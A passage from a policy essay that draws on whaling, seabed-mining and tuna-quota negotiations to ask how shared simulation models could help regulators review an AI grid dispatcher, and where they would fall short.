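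This resembles every-model consensus more than a mixture rule, because a variant has to work in each scenario separately. A country that wants smaller catches could therefore gain a lot by adding a scenario in which the stocks are easy to deplete. The main safeguard is that further trials are meant to be based on new information. When there is none, the scientists do only a light review, updating the catch and population figures. The IWC chose a fuller review for common minke whales in the North Atlantic.

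The commission has never used the procedure to set commercial catches, although such reviews support its quotas for aboriginal hunting. *Role and Problems of the Scientific Committee of the International Whaling Commission* (Morishita and Goodman, 2005) attributes this to the division between countries that accept managed whaling and those that oppose all whaling. Morishita worked for Japan's fisheries agency and Goodman for a Japanese whale research institute, so this is one side's account. Still, a country that can prevent the commission from using a simulation's result has no need to distort the simulation.

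### An outside model of seabed mining

During the United Nations talks on the Law of the Sea in the 1970s, delegations had to decide what companies should pay for the right to mine metals from the deep seabed. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built a cost model of a seabed mine, and delegations with opposed interests came to accept it as a common basis for testing their proposals. This arrangement was much like the agreed-facts version of consensus, except that outsiders had supplied the facts. The delegations could still argue about the inputs, but none could submit its own slanted model and demand that the others give it weight.

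In *The computer as mediator*, Sebenius (1982) studied four negotiations in which models played a part. He found that a model that appears independent and credible can reveal deals that benefit both sides. It can also let negotiators abandon an entrenched position because of its results, without appearing to give in to an opponent. This second benefit could matter in a safety check, where a gas-plant owner who has publicly claimed a risk of 0.0046 would probably find it easier to accept a lower figure from an outsider than from the wind-farm owner.

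Sebenius also warns that models may be irrelevant when the parties' basic values clash. Richardson recounts in *Law in the Making* that the new Reagan administration announced in March 1981 that the United States was not ready to conclude the treaty. The dispute over seabed mining lasted until a further agreement in 1994. So the outside model helped with the part of the negotiation it addressed, but it wasn't enough to secure agreement on the whole treaty.

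A model that all the parties accept can still be wrong. Broadus and Hoagland (1984) observed that the economic prospects for seabed mining seemed to be collapsing even as countries fought over the rules for it. That doesn't show that the MIT model was wrong, since metal prices may have changed in ways nobody expected. But when parties accept an outside model, they can stop debating an assumption too early.

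### What an AI regulator would lack

Tuna scientists had records of catches by age going back to 1969 and added to them each year. A regulator reviewing an AI dispatcher that has never run has no comparable data. The regulator could start with a small deployment and agree in advance on a formula that expands or shrinks it depending on what faults occur. This would copy the most successful part of the tuna case, and it should work for common faults such as voltage sags, though not for rare disasters. Lowering a catch limit can usually repair the damage from three years of setting it too high, but not every failure of a powerful AI system can be repaired.

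The tuna countries would also all have lost their fishery if the stock collapsed, so even a delegation that wanted a larger quota had a reason to care whether its model was right. The gas-plant owner has no such reason, because it loses nothing if a safe dispatcher never runs.

Only three delegations took part in 1998, and their scientists had worked together since 1982. The scientists could learn one another's habits and expected to meet again. An AI review open to any stakeholder would include parties that join for one decision and then leave. A company might also encourage friendly groups to join in order to gain more weight or signatures.

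Even with these advantages, the CCSBT took 17 years from its founding to adopt a formula it went on to use. Tuna biology changed little in that time, so models from the 1990s were still worth repairing in 2009. A model of an AI system's behavior may be out of date as soon as the developer releases the next version.
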